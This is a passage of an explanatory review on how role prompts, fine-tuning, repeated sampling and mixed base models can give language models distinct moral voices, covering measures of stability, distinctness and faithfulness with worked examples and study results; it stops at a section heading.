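# Role prompts, fine-tuning on moral traditions and mixed base models as sources of distinct moral voices

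## Background: ways to give language models distinct moral voices, and three tests for them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can hold a moral discussion in which each participant speaks for a different outlook. Suppose a hospital ethics committee sets up such a panel of a Kantian, a utilitarian, a Buddhist and a Catholic, and asks whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. The committee gets four answers, each in a recognisably different vocabulary. The same model may have written all of them, with a different one-line instruction placed before the question each time.

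Each participant in such a panel is a *voice*. The school of thought it speaks for, with its own texts, authorities and ways of reasoning, is a *tradition*. The committee wants to know whether it has heard four different outlooks or the same outlook expressed in four styles. This is harder to tell than it looks, partly because the traditions do not differ as neatly as stock characters would.

The Kantian's answer is the easiest to predict. In his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, Kant forbids lying even to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is in the house, because he holds that truthfulness in statements one cannot avoid making is an unconditional duty. The Kant scholar Jens Timmermann describes the duty not to lie as Kant's prime example of a strict obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*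 defines utilitarianism as assessing actions by how well they promote happiness, so a utilitarian could approve or reject the lie, depending on what it would do to this patient and to other patients' trust in their doctors.

The USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the United States bishops' edition of the official summary of doctrine, condemns lying as wrong by its very nature. It also denies that the right to be told the truth is unconditional, and leaves believers to judge in each situation whether to reveal it. A Catholic doctor therefore may not lie but may sometimes withhold the truth. A Buddhist would probably start from the precept against false speech, but some Mahayana texts excuse a deception as "skilful means" if it saves people, so a Buddhist voice has to come from a particular Buddhist tradition.

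Panels of this kind already exist. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) presents ADEPT, a system that stages debates among six voices and then takes a secret ballot. The voices debated who should get a ventilator when a regional health system has 32 machines for 58 patients. They included a Catholic bioethicist, a Kantian deontologist and a consequentialist, and all six ran on the same model, OpenAI's o3.

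### How a model comes to answer, and where each method acts

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining, the first stage of training, as learning to predict what comes next in texts such as books, news articles and forum threads. Predicting well requires some grasp of how different speakers think, since a politician's speech continues differently from a quarrel between colleagues. According to the paper, pretraining therefore leaves the model able to imitate a very large number of characters. The resulting *pretrained checkpoint* continues text and serves only as a rudimentary assistant.

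Post-training turns the checkpoint into the assistant that people use. Developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce the responses they prefer. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines one character from the cast, "the Assistant", though they are unsure how complete that account is. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of an open model family. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), then ran two shorter stages of similar training. Post-training had three parts: imitation of example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For their larger model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

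When someone uses the finished model, its weights (the numbers that training has set) no longer change. What varies is the *prompt*, meaning the question, any standing instruction and the conversation so far. From the prompt the model computes a score for every possible next token, and *sampling* turns those scores into a choice. For a question that wants a rating from 0 to 5, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, divide the model's score for each digit by a number T, the *temperature*, raise the constant e (about 2.718) to that power, and scale the six results so that they add up to 1. The chances of any two ratings a and b then stand in the ratio

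$$\frac{\Pr(a)}{\Pr(b)} = e^{(z_a - z_b)/T}$$

where z_a and z_b are the model's scores for the two digits. Take a simpler choice, between "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the model answers "yes" about 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, at 2 it is 62%, and at 0.1 a "no" practically never appears.

Each of the four ways of producing voices intervenes somewhere in this sequence.

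Repeated sampling acts at the last step, when the model's answer is drawn. The experimenter asks the same question many times, perhaps at a raised temperature, and treats the different answers as different participants. In the example above, a higher temperature makes "no" more common but never more likely than "yes". Temperature only shifts probability among answers that already have some, and it does not favour any moral tradition.

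A *role prompt* changes the text the model reads. Costa and colleagues use the line "You are roleplaying as the following persona:" followed by a brief description. Zohny wrote a much fuller specification for each voice, with a core principle, characteristic questions, criteria for deciding and a list of forbidden moves. Neither prompt changes the model's weights, so it has to draw on what the model already learned in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and finds that directions taken from early in pretraining still steer the model after post-training. This fits the idea that a role prompt draws on material the model learned before it was trained to be the Assistant. However, a trait is much simpler than a moral tradition, and a model that can sound stern on request may still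 not understand Kant well enough to apply his ethics.

*Fine-tuning* changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen texts, such as the writings of one tradition. The new leaning then persists without an instruction in the prompt. Many projects use a method called LoRA to train only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) made six "community" models this way, using left-, centre- and right-leaning news and social media. It started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so the new texts added to the model's assistant habits rather than replacing them.

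The remaining method runs each voice on a different developer's model. It can vary an earlier stage of training than the other methods can, since the models may differ in pretraining as well as post-training. A panel can also vary post-training alone by using Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Ettinger and colleagues made both from the same pretrained checkpoint. Mixing models might produce disagreement, as might resampling one model, but only a role prompt or a fine-tuning set directs a voice toward a named tradition such as Buddhism. A committee can also combine the methods, for example by giving four role prompts to four developers' models.

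The literature uses "base model" in two senses. Marks and colleagues mean a model that has had only pretraining, while Zohny uses "base LLM" for o3, a finished product. *Modular Pluralism* uses the term in both senses. Its community models plug into "a base LLM", and its experiments contrast "unaligned base models" with their aligned versions. From here on, *base model* means the underlying model a voice runs on, as its developer released it, which is usually a finished chat model. A model that has had only pretraining is called a *pretrained checkpoint*. Without this distinction, "the voices differ by base model" would leave open whether post-training contributed to the difference.

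### Stability, distinctness and faithfulness

*Stability* is how consistently a voice gives the same answer when someone asks again, rewords the question or argues back. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and requires its values to be consistent but not its behaviour to be identical in every situation. A Catholic voice is still stable if it advises discretion when the patient has not asked and candour when the patient has. It is unstable if it forbids the lie in one run and allows it in the next on the same facts.

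This is harder to judge when agents argue with each other. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports a "self-alignment rate", which is the share of debates ending in agreement where an agent's final answer matches its first. A low rate could mean that agents caved in or that good arguments persuaded them, which is presumably something people hope for when they deliberate.

Zohny's panels show how hard the two are to separate. Zohny ran the ventilator debate twice, keeping four voices and replacing the Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with the deontologist and a legal adviser. Three of the four continuing voices changed their votes. The consequentialist had backed a rule that allowed doctors to withdraw a ventilator from one patient and give it to another, but on the second panel it gave new weight to litigation and lost public trust, and dropped the rule. A consequentialist may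 change position on learning of new consequences, but this one never explained where the new weights came from, and Zohny calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient". Because Zohny ran only two debates, at a temperature of 0.7, some of the changes may be due to sampling.

*Distinctness* is how much voices differ in their answers or their reasons, beyond the random variation within each voice. For example, two runs of the same Kantian voice will differ somewhat, so a gap between the Kantian and utilitarian voices counts only to the extent that it exceeds this variation.

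*Faithfulness* is how far a voice reasons and concludes as informed members of its tradition would. (Researchers who study models' explanations use the same word for something else, namely whether a stated reason matches the computation that produced the answer.)

A voice can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. For example, a Catholic voice that insists in every run that the doctor must tell the patient everything at once is stable and clearly distinct from the utilitarian voice, but it misrepresents Catholicism, which leaves room for discretion. Anyone designing a panel will be tempted to use such caricatures because exaggerated voices are easy to recognise.

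Low distinctness counts against a method only on questions where the traditions themselves disagree. If the Kantian and the Catholic both answer, every time and correctly, that the doctor may not lie, they are stable and faithful even though their verdicts are the same. Such agreement may be common. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of religious counsel, compared the advice of seven Protestant traditions on the same everyday pastoral questions, working from each tradition's own authoritative texts, and found the concrete advice identical on 78% of the questions. Seven voices that reproduced this result would look like a failed attempt at diversity, but any prompt that pushed them further apart would make them less faithful to their traditions.

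The remaining combination is a voice that starts well but does not last. In one of Kadous and colleagues' cases, a practising Catholic is medical proxy for a father with terminal cancer and must decide about assisted dying. The model's first response rejected assisted dying and suggested palliative care and talking to a priest, which scored +1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside for a second. It did, gave great weight to the father's autonomous choice under secular ethics, and scored −1. The model was advising a Catholic rather than playing one, but a panellist that behaved this way would have been recognisably and correctly Catholic only until the first objection.

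### Verdict and grounds

A voice's *verdict* is the moral answer it gives, and its *grounds* are the reasons it offers. The Kantian and the utilitarian might both tell the doctor not to lie but on different grounds, and comparing only their verdicts would miss that difference. Kant's reason is that a lie wrongs mankind in general, because it weakens trust in statements generally and with it every right that rests on contract. The utilitarian's might be that patients are more frightened when they suspect their doctors of lying out of kindness.

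The opposite mismatch also occurs. A "Kantian" voice that forbids the lie because the patient will find out and be upset has reached Kant's verdict by utilitarian reasoning. But a marker who treated every mention of consequences as un-Kantian would sometimes be wrong, because Kant discusses them too. In the same essay, he warns that a liar must answer for the consequences, however unforeseen, and imagines the victim slipping out of the house and meeting the murderer because of a well-meant lie.

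Both of Zohny's debates ended in a four-to-two vote for the same policy, which ranks patients by prognosis and breaks ties for the last machine with a lottery weighted towards deprived areas and health workers. Only the disability-rights advocate voted for it both times. The first majority based its case on the sanctity of life and relationships of care, the second on legal risk and public trust. Anyone who recorded only the outcome would have concluded that changing the panel had no effect. Zohny also raises the possibility that the lottery may have won twice because o3 favours solutions that look equitable, whatever role it is given.

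*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models agree with people on moral judgements and on the principles behind them. Human annotators and several models judged 500 short moral questions and, on most kinds of question, also chose the principles behind their judgements. Three leading models matched the human majority's judgement on 88 to 89% of items. The overlap in principles (the number that a person and a model both chose, divided by the number that either chose) was only 0.35 for everyday wrongdoing and 0.235 for questions about duties and excuses.

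Those two figures are less damning than they look, because the people's overlap with one another was only 0.42 and 0.265. Two annotators who agree that an act is wrong will often name different things wrong with it. The kinds of reasons chosen are better evidence that models and people really diverge. Asked why an excuse fails, people most often marked it as irrelevant to the duty, while the models most often marked it as morally wrong. In one item, a driver asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators did so because theft has no bearing on the toll, while every model did so because theft is wrong. The leading models also overlapped with one another (0.69 on everyday wrongdoing) far more than the people did, which is not encouraging for anyone hoping to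 get different grounds from a panel of models by different developers.

Machidon and colleagues treat these as expressed grounds, which may not be what caused the model's answer. That caveat matters less than usual for a panel, since the committee reads the arguments and can weigh them regardless of what produced them. But the procedure does have to take the arguments into account. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), each agent gives one of five verdicts with an explanation of up to two paragraphs, and the debate ends as soon as the verdicts match, even if the agents' reasons are incompatible.

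### Robustness and susceptibility

Costa and colleagues give the most explicit numbers for stability and distinctness. They had each model play 100 characters, each defined by a short description, and answer the 30 scored questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological survey with ratings from 0 to 5. They asked every question ten times per character.

Write μ_pq for the mean rating that role p gives to question q, and σ_pq for the standard deviation of its repeated ratings, which is roughly how far a typical answer falls from that mean. *Robustness*, R, is 1 divided by the average of these standard deviations over all roles P and questions Q:

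$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}, \qquad \bar{\sigma} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}$$

*Susceptibility*, S, measures how far the roles pull the answers apart. For each question one takes the standard deviation of the role means, τ_q, and then averages over the questions:

$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\tau_q, \qquad \tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar{\mu}_q)^2}$$

Here μ̄_q is the average of the role means for that question.

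For example, suppose we ask two voices four times each how far they agree, from 0 to 5, that a doctor may sometimes lie to a dying patient. Voice A answers 4, 4, 5, 3 and voice B answers 2, 2, 1, 3. The means are 4 and 2, and their average is 3. Each mean is 1 away from that average, so S is √((1 + 1)/2) = 1.

For R, voice A's answers differ from their mean by 0, 0, 1 and −1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Costa and colleagues divide by one less than the number of answers, the usual correction when estimating variance from a sample, so the variance is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.82. Voice B has the same spread, so R is 1/0.82, or about 1.2. The voices differ clearly on average, but each answered 3 once, so an answer of 3 alone doesn't show which voice gave it.

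Two voices with no real difference between them would still have a small S by chance, about 0.2 on average with this spread and only four answers each. S also reduces a larger panel to one figure. Four voices with means of 4, 4, 2 and 2 have an S of 1 as well, although the panel contains two pairs that nobody could tell apart.

R has a different weakness because anyone can raise it by lowering the temperature T. As T approaches zero, the model repeats its most likely answer and R grows without limit, so R values can be compared only at the same temperature. Costa and colleagues used 0.1 and found that models differ far more in R than in S. A high R also shows only that the voice answers consistently when the same question is repeated. R doesn't measure how the voice responds when a user argues back, which was the central issue in the assisted-dying case above.

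Neither R nor S measures faithfulness. If we call voice A the utilitarian and voice B the Kantian, the ratings look roughly plausible, though a little permissive for a Kantian. If we swap the labels, the ratings become absurd, but R is still 1.2 and S is still 1.

### Ways to check faithfulness

The most direct check is to ask people who know the tradition. Zohny wants ethicists to peer-review the voices for faithfulness, because the care ethicist in the first debate wrote convincing prose but supported its claims with two inaccurate citations. Expert time is scarce, and many projects use weaker checks. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which puts student discussion groups together with a care ethicist, a deontologist and a pragmatist, went ahead once pilot participants reported that each agent represented its perspective consistently. These reports are useful evidence that the voices came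 across as intended, but they don't show whether a Kantian would accept the deontologist, and a caricature might well have passed the same check.

A rubric tied to a canonical text scales better. For each scenario, Kadous and colleagues list the relevant passages and the direction faithful advice should take, and two language models score the answers against this guidance. Competent reviewers audited the guidance for three of the eight traditions. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026), a benchmark of Christian pastoral guidance, also marks answers down for glossing over the differences between traditions or presenting the model's default voice as the neutral Christian position.

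Someone still has to choose the text, and that choice can determine the verdict on a case. The English Catechism on the Holy See's website defines lying as leading into error "someone who has the right to know the truth". The United States bishops' edition doesn't include that clause. Suppose an estranged nephew telephones the ward to ask whether the patient is dying. A Catholic voice could use the website's wording, but not the bishops', to argue that a false answer to him is not a lie. A voice that had learned one text would therefore lose marks under a rubric built on the other.

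One test compares a model's answers with survey responses from real people. *Modular Pluralism* counts how often a model's likeliest answer matches the most common answer in a given group of Americans, and measures how much the model's distribution of answers differs from a whole country's. This works for large groups that pollsters reach, such as Catholics, but not for Kantians. Surveys also measure what members think rather than what their tradition teaches, and many Catholics might tell a kind lie even though their Church forbids it. For philosophical schools, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) instead trains models on different moral theories and counts how often each model agrees with statements typical of deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics. Agreeing with a theory's statements is easier than applying the theory to a patient's case, so a good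 score is only a minimum requirement.

Keyword counts are the weakest check. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) scores moral outlook by counting listed words per 1,000 words of text, and its list of 25 terms for care and harm includes "protect", "help" and "harm". On such a list, "a lie would protect her from harm" and "a lie would not protect her from harm" get two matches each, although their meanings are opposite.

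## Sampling one model repeatedly

The easiest way to fill a panel is to ask one model the same question six times. The six participants share a prompt and weights, so they differ only through random sampling.

### What temperature changes

The temperature rule also works directly on probabilities, without the scores. If an option has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

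$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In other words, raise each probability to the power 1/T, then divide by the total.

Suppose a model, asked whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, answers "no" with probability 0.90, "the doctor may avoid the subject" with probability 0.09 and "yes" with probability 0.01. Sampling at temperature 1.5 raises each probability to the power 2/3, which gives 0.932, 0.201 and 0.046. Dividing these by their sum, 1.179, gives the new probabilities of 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04.

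| Temperature | "No" | "Avoid the subject" | "Yes" | Chance that six answers are all "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | almost 0 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 12% |

"No" comes first in every row because raising probabilities to the same positive power preserves their order. At very high temperatures, the probability of each answer approaches one third, so the panel would split the same way on any question. Changing the temperature therefore spreads or concentrates the answers from one outlook without adding a second. Some debate systems give each participant its own temperature, but that only changes how often each one departs from the same most likely answer.

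### How early words can change the verdict

The fixed order holds for one choice at a time. A written argument involves hundreds of choices, and an early one can determine its conclusion. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took single answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token, they substituted other likely tokens and had the model finish the text many times. In their illustration, a model working out who the British head of state is ends with Queen Elizabeth if it writes that the year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. They found many such forks across seven kinds of task, some of them at punctuation marks.

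Because of this, temperature can change which verdict is most common. Suppose a model opens its answer with "Honesty" 55% of the time, "Kindness" 25% and "Mercy" 20%, and that it always forbids the lie after "Honesty" and allows it after the other two. At temperature 1 it forbids the lie 55% of the time. At temperature 2 the openings have probabilities of 44%, 30% and 26%, so it allows the lie 56% of the time, even though the openings rank in the same order. The model could already produce both lines of argument, though, and chance decides which one a participant gets.

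### Why post-training tends to narrow the range

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many options a model effectively has at each step. Their "branching factor" is e raised to the average entropy per token, where entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures uncertainty. It equals the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. If we treat the doctor question as a single step, its branching factor is 1.43 at temperature 1 and 1.85 at temperature 1.5.

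In the models tested, post-training cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. In some cases it fell from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer, where a different choice would have mattered most. With so few options left, the sampling settings matter less. On science and maths exam questions, the loosest settings lowered accuracy by 19% in the pretrained Llama-3-70B but by only 3% in its post-trained version. The gap was smaller for a pair of 8-billion-parameter models, where accuracy fell by 31% in the pretrained model and 20% in the post-trained one.

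Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the people who rate answers for post-training, since people tend to like text that sounds familiar. They model the reward for an answer y as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of π_ref(y), the probability that the pretrained checkpoint gives it. Training then maximises this reward, with a penalty of strength β for straying from the checkpoint. Among answers of equal quality, the best solution is

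$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

This is the temperature formula with T = 1/γ. If γ is 2, a checkpoint that gave our three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 becomes a model that gives them 0.99, 0.01 and almost 0, without any change to the sampling temperature. To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings. Raters still found the more typical answer more helpful, with α at about 0.6. Moral questions seem especially open to this effect, since raters may find several answers equally good.

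On this account, a user could undo the narrowing by setting the temperature to γ. In practice, the concentration can be far too strong for the temperatures a provider allows. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A every time. On some tasks of this kind, the leading option's score was 14 points ahead of the next. With that gap, a 70/30 split would require e^(14/T) = 7/3, which gives a temperature T of about 17, and the provider's maximum is 2.

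Raters' tastes can't be the only cause, because Jang and colleagues found the same failure in a Mistral model that, according to its public description, was post-trained only to imitate example answers, without learning from preferences. The examples may be too uniform. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage, drawing 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The finished Think model kept 38% of the pretrained checkpoint's diversity, and Instruct kept 34%. Think lost 62% in the first stage alone, when it was trained to imitate text from only two other models.

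Its loss was even larger, at 78%, on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested questions of value. Across the tasks, vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more varied while meanings converged, so six answers from such a model can use different words and make the same point.

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can't separate out the mistakes this way. Narrowing also isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

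### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of repeated sampling on moral questions. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post to remove the forum's style, and the researchers kept only the 7.2% that the same model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. Each judgment consists of a verdict and a reason.

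Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, at temperature 1. In the preprint, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) also tried temperature 0, which matched people's verdicts less well. The share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best single models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points on the dilemmas that divided people most. On those dilemmas, the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

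Russo and colleagues extracted the values mentioned in every reason given by models and people, and sorted them into 60 types. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, while people's ten most frequent made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values appear in both top tens, so the models mostly mention values that people also mention often, and seldom mention the others.

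The human figure pools thousands of commenters, any one of whom might rely on a few favourite values as heavily as a model does. It is therefore a fair standard for a panel but not for a single voice. The study also compares finished models with people, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from post-training. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the forum is English-speaking and mostly reflects Western norms.

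Russo and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, changes the prompt. They count how often each value appears in people's reasons, overall and by topic. For each answer, they draw a small profile of weighted values from the topic's distribution and tell the model to judge the dilemma by it. A profile might give honesty a weight of 0.5, compassion 0.3 and family harmony 0.2. The average gap in verdicts fell to 8 points, compared with 22 for the best alternative, which pooled all ten models. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 to 5. The top ten values' share dropped to 51.3%.

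On 300 new dilemmas the improvement was smaller but still large, from 24 points to 11. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care and loyalty, gave no improvement, so the detail in the 60 values seems to matter.

These gains come from varying the instruction, which plain resampling keeps the same. A profile also contains much less than a moral tradition. A Kantian and a Catholic could both rank honesty first and still disagree about why lying is wrong, or whether staying silent counts as lying.

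### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for a set of answers in one reply, typically five, each with a probability. They reason that the most typical response to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, whereas the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. On a poetry task, a 70-billion-parameter model retained about 67% of its pretrained checkpoint's diversity after preference training when prompted this way, compared with 24% under direct requests. Raising the temperature increased diversity further.

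A list can also be more accurate than repeated draws. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 survey questions with those of real Americans, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The distance was 0.46 when they asked the model to play 100 people one at a time, and 0.22 when they asked it once to state how the population would answer. The model evidently had information about the spread of opinion that its separate answers didn't reflect.

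The method lowered quality in smaller models, and very long lists were worse than short ones. Asking for probabilities may also add little variety over asking for a plain list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 90% of the possible answers to simple questions within 50 attempts when asked to list them all, and 84% when asked for probabilities too.

### Training for a wider spread

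In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) change the model's weights instead. They assembled more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, including survey answers, poems and random numbers. Each training example contains a task description followed by several outputs in random order, often all from the same person. The model learns to predict only the outputs. It has only the description when predicting the first output, so it does best by matching the distribution of real answers. With each later output, it can use the earlier ones to learn more about who is answering.

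They started from pretrained checkpoints with 8 to 14 billion parameters and generated 100 outputs for each of 22 new tasks. The spectrum-tuned models averaged 36.7 different valid answers, the ordinary post-trained versions 11.7 and the pretrained checkpoints 5.8. On opinion questions, the spectrum-tuned models also came much closer to the distribution of human answers than the post-trained versions did, and usually came as close as the checkpoints or closer.

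The tuned models' most relevant feature for producing distinct voices is their ability to pick up one person's outlook from examples. Given up to 21 of a respondent's answers to the World Values Survey, the spectrum-tuned Gemma model predicted further answers correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the ordinary post-trained version, a small gain for a method designed for the purpose. The tuned models also generally did worse than post-trained ones on standard tests of ability and often failed to follow instructions about length, which would be a handicap in a structured debate.

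### Whether a draw can become a lasting voice

Suppose two participants are both draws from the doctor example at temperature 1.5. If the committee asks again, the chance that the first participant repeats its own answer is 0.79² + 0.17² + 0.04², or about 66%. The chance that it matches the other participant's answer is also 66%. A participant that said "yes" the first time has a 4% chance of saying it again, the same as everyone else on the panel. Each participant resembles the others exactly as much as it resembles itself, so the panel has no distinctness. Lowering the temperature makes participants repeat themselves more often, but it also makes them match each other more often by the same amount.

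Repeated sampling is still useful for measuring the random variation within a voice. Verbalized sampling doesn't remove the problem, because the third answer on one list is unrelated to the third answer on the next. When Zhang and colleagues simulated people deciding whether to donate to charity, they drew one candidate reply at each turn, and a persona in the prompt kept the character consistent.

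Adding a persona can make a model's answers very repeatable. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeats for 57% of the pairs of persona and survey question they tested. They count this as a failure because real people with the same demographic profile disagree, but someone designing a panel of moral voices would see it as stability. Their partial fix is to vary the question's wording and the order of its options between calls. This brings the simulated population closer to the real one, but it does so by making each persona's answers depend on the wording, which is a fault in a moral voice.

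A designer who likes one of the sampled answers can preserve its outlook by describing it in the instructions given with every later question. Those instructions are a role prompt, and the designer still has to decide which moral tradition, if any, the answer represents.

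## Role prompts: how far a role changes a model's moral answers

A designer who wants a Kantian on the panel can use a role prompt to tell a model to be one. The prompt becomes part of the text that the model continues. After "You are a utilitarian", words about suffering and numbers of people become more likely and words about duty less likely, because training texts with such descriptions tended to continue that way.

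If a model has learned to imitate many characters, as Marks and colleagues think, we can write the effect of a role as

$$\Pr(\text{answer}\mid \text{question, role})=\sum_c \Pr(c\mid \text{question, role})\;\Pr(\text{answer}\mid \text{question},c)$$

where c runs over the characters. The first factor is how well a character fits the prompt, and the second is how that character would answer. The model doesn't carry out this sum explicitly, but the formula shows what can go wrong. "You are a utilitarian" fits a moral philosopher, a student summarising Mill before an exam and a film villain who kills a few people to save many, and the panel may get a blend of them. The Assistant also stays in the sum, since post-training gave it so much weight.

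Pretraining seems to supply most of these characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found usable directions for some traits within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, though humour had barely emerged by the end. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in all seven pretrained checkpoints it examined, a linear boundary in the model's internal activity separated the language of each of five moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, though some separations were weak.

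### From a bare label to a stated theory

Role prompts differ mainly in how much they leave the model to guess. The shortest give only a label, such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora", one of Costa and colleagues' roles. This label mentions no moral views, so the model has to guess them from what it has learned from texts about such people.

A demographic profile narrows a model's guess about a person's moral views. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* built 500 profiles from age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Ideology bears directly on values, but a model has to infer how being 40 or French would affect someone's answer to a moral dilemma.

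Adding biographical detail to a role prompt can weaken the effect of the trait the designer wants, so giving a Kantian character a full life story may make the model's answers less Kantian. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, inserted a single statement about a trait into a long life profile. In pretrained checkpoints, the statement had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. Effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The rest of the profile may already have narrowed the possible characters to a few, so that one more sentence changes little, although the prompt's length or the statement's position could also be responsible.

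The most direct role prompt states the moral theory. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) tested some personas that valued care and fairness and others that valued loyalty, authority and purity. Three models shifted strongly in the intended direction on a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models that failed the questionnaire's attention checks did not respond to the personas. The shifts are limited evidence, because a model that rates loyalty highly after reading a prompt about valuing loyalty may only be following the instruction. Zohny's longer specifications are a harder test, because the model has to apply the stated principle to a case about ventilators.

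### A hundred roles on fifteen models

Costa and colleagues tested 15 models from six developers. They asked each model all 30 questions ten times in each of the 100 roles, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. They sent each question separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and had the model give its rating before its reasons.

Robustness (R) is high when a role's repeated answers stay close together, and susceptibility (S) is high when different roles' average answers are far apart. Their product is the spread between roles divided by the spread within a role.

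| Developer's models | Robustness R | Susceptibility S | R × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (2) | 92–108 | 0.75 | 69–81 |
| Gemini (2) | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 | 10–22 |
| GPT (5) | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 | 8–12 |
| Llama (2) | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek (2) | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 | 2.3–3.2 |
| Grok (2) | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 | 2.6–3.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as robust as DeepSeek V3. The standard deviation of DeepSeek V3's repeated answers averaged 0.31, about what would result if one answer in every set of ten differed by one point from the other nine (0.32). Claude Sonnet 4.5's averaged 0.009, equivalent to one such answer in about 34 sets. The developer accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and model size made no systematic difference.

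Susceptibility varied much less across models than robustness did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most susceptible model, scored 1.6 times as high as GPT-4o Mini, the least susceptible. Robustness and susceptibility were almost uncorrelated across models, so a model that answers consistently in one role may still answer differently in another.

Even in the least steady model, the roles differed from one another by more than twice the random variation within a role. On average, then, roles produce distinct voices, which repeated sampling can't do, though any particular pair of roles might still be indistinguishable.

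Roles changed the ratings of some values much more than others. Without a role, the models' average rating was 4.11 for care, 2.55 for authority and 1.95 for purity. One role raised authority to 4.58 and purity to 4.40, but care only to 4.20. A role can evidently raise the ratings of values that the default character rates low, which is useful for a panel meant to include religious or traditionalist outlooks.

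### Temperature and the 33-fold gap

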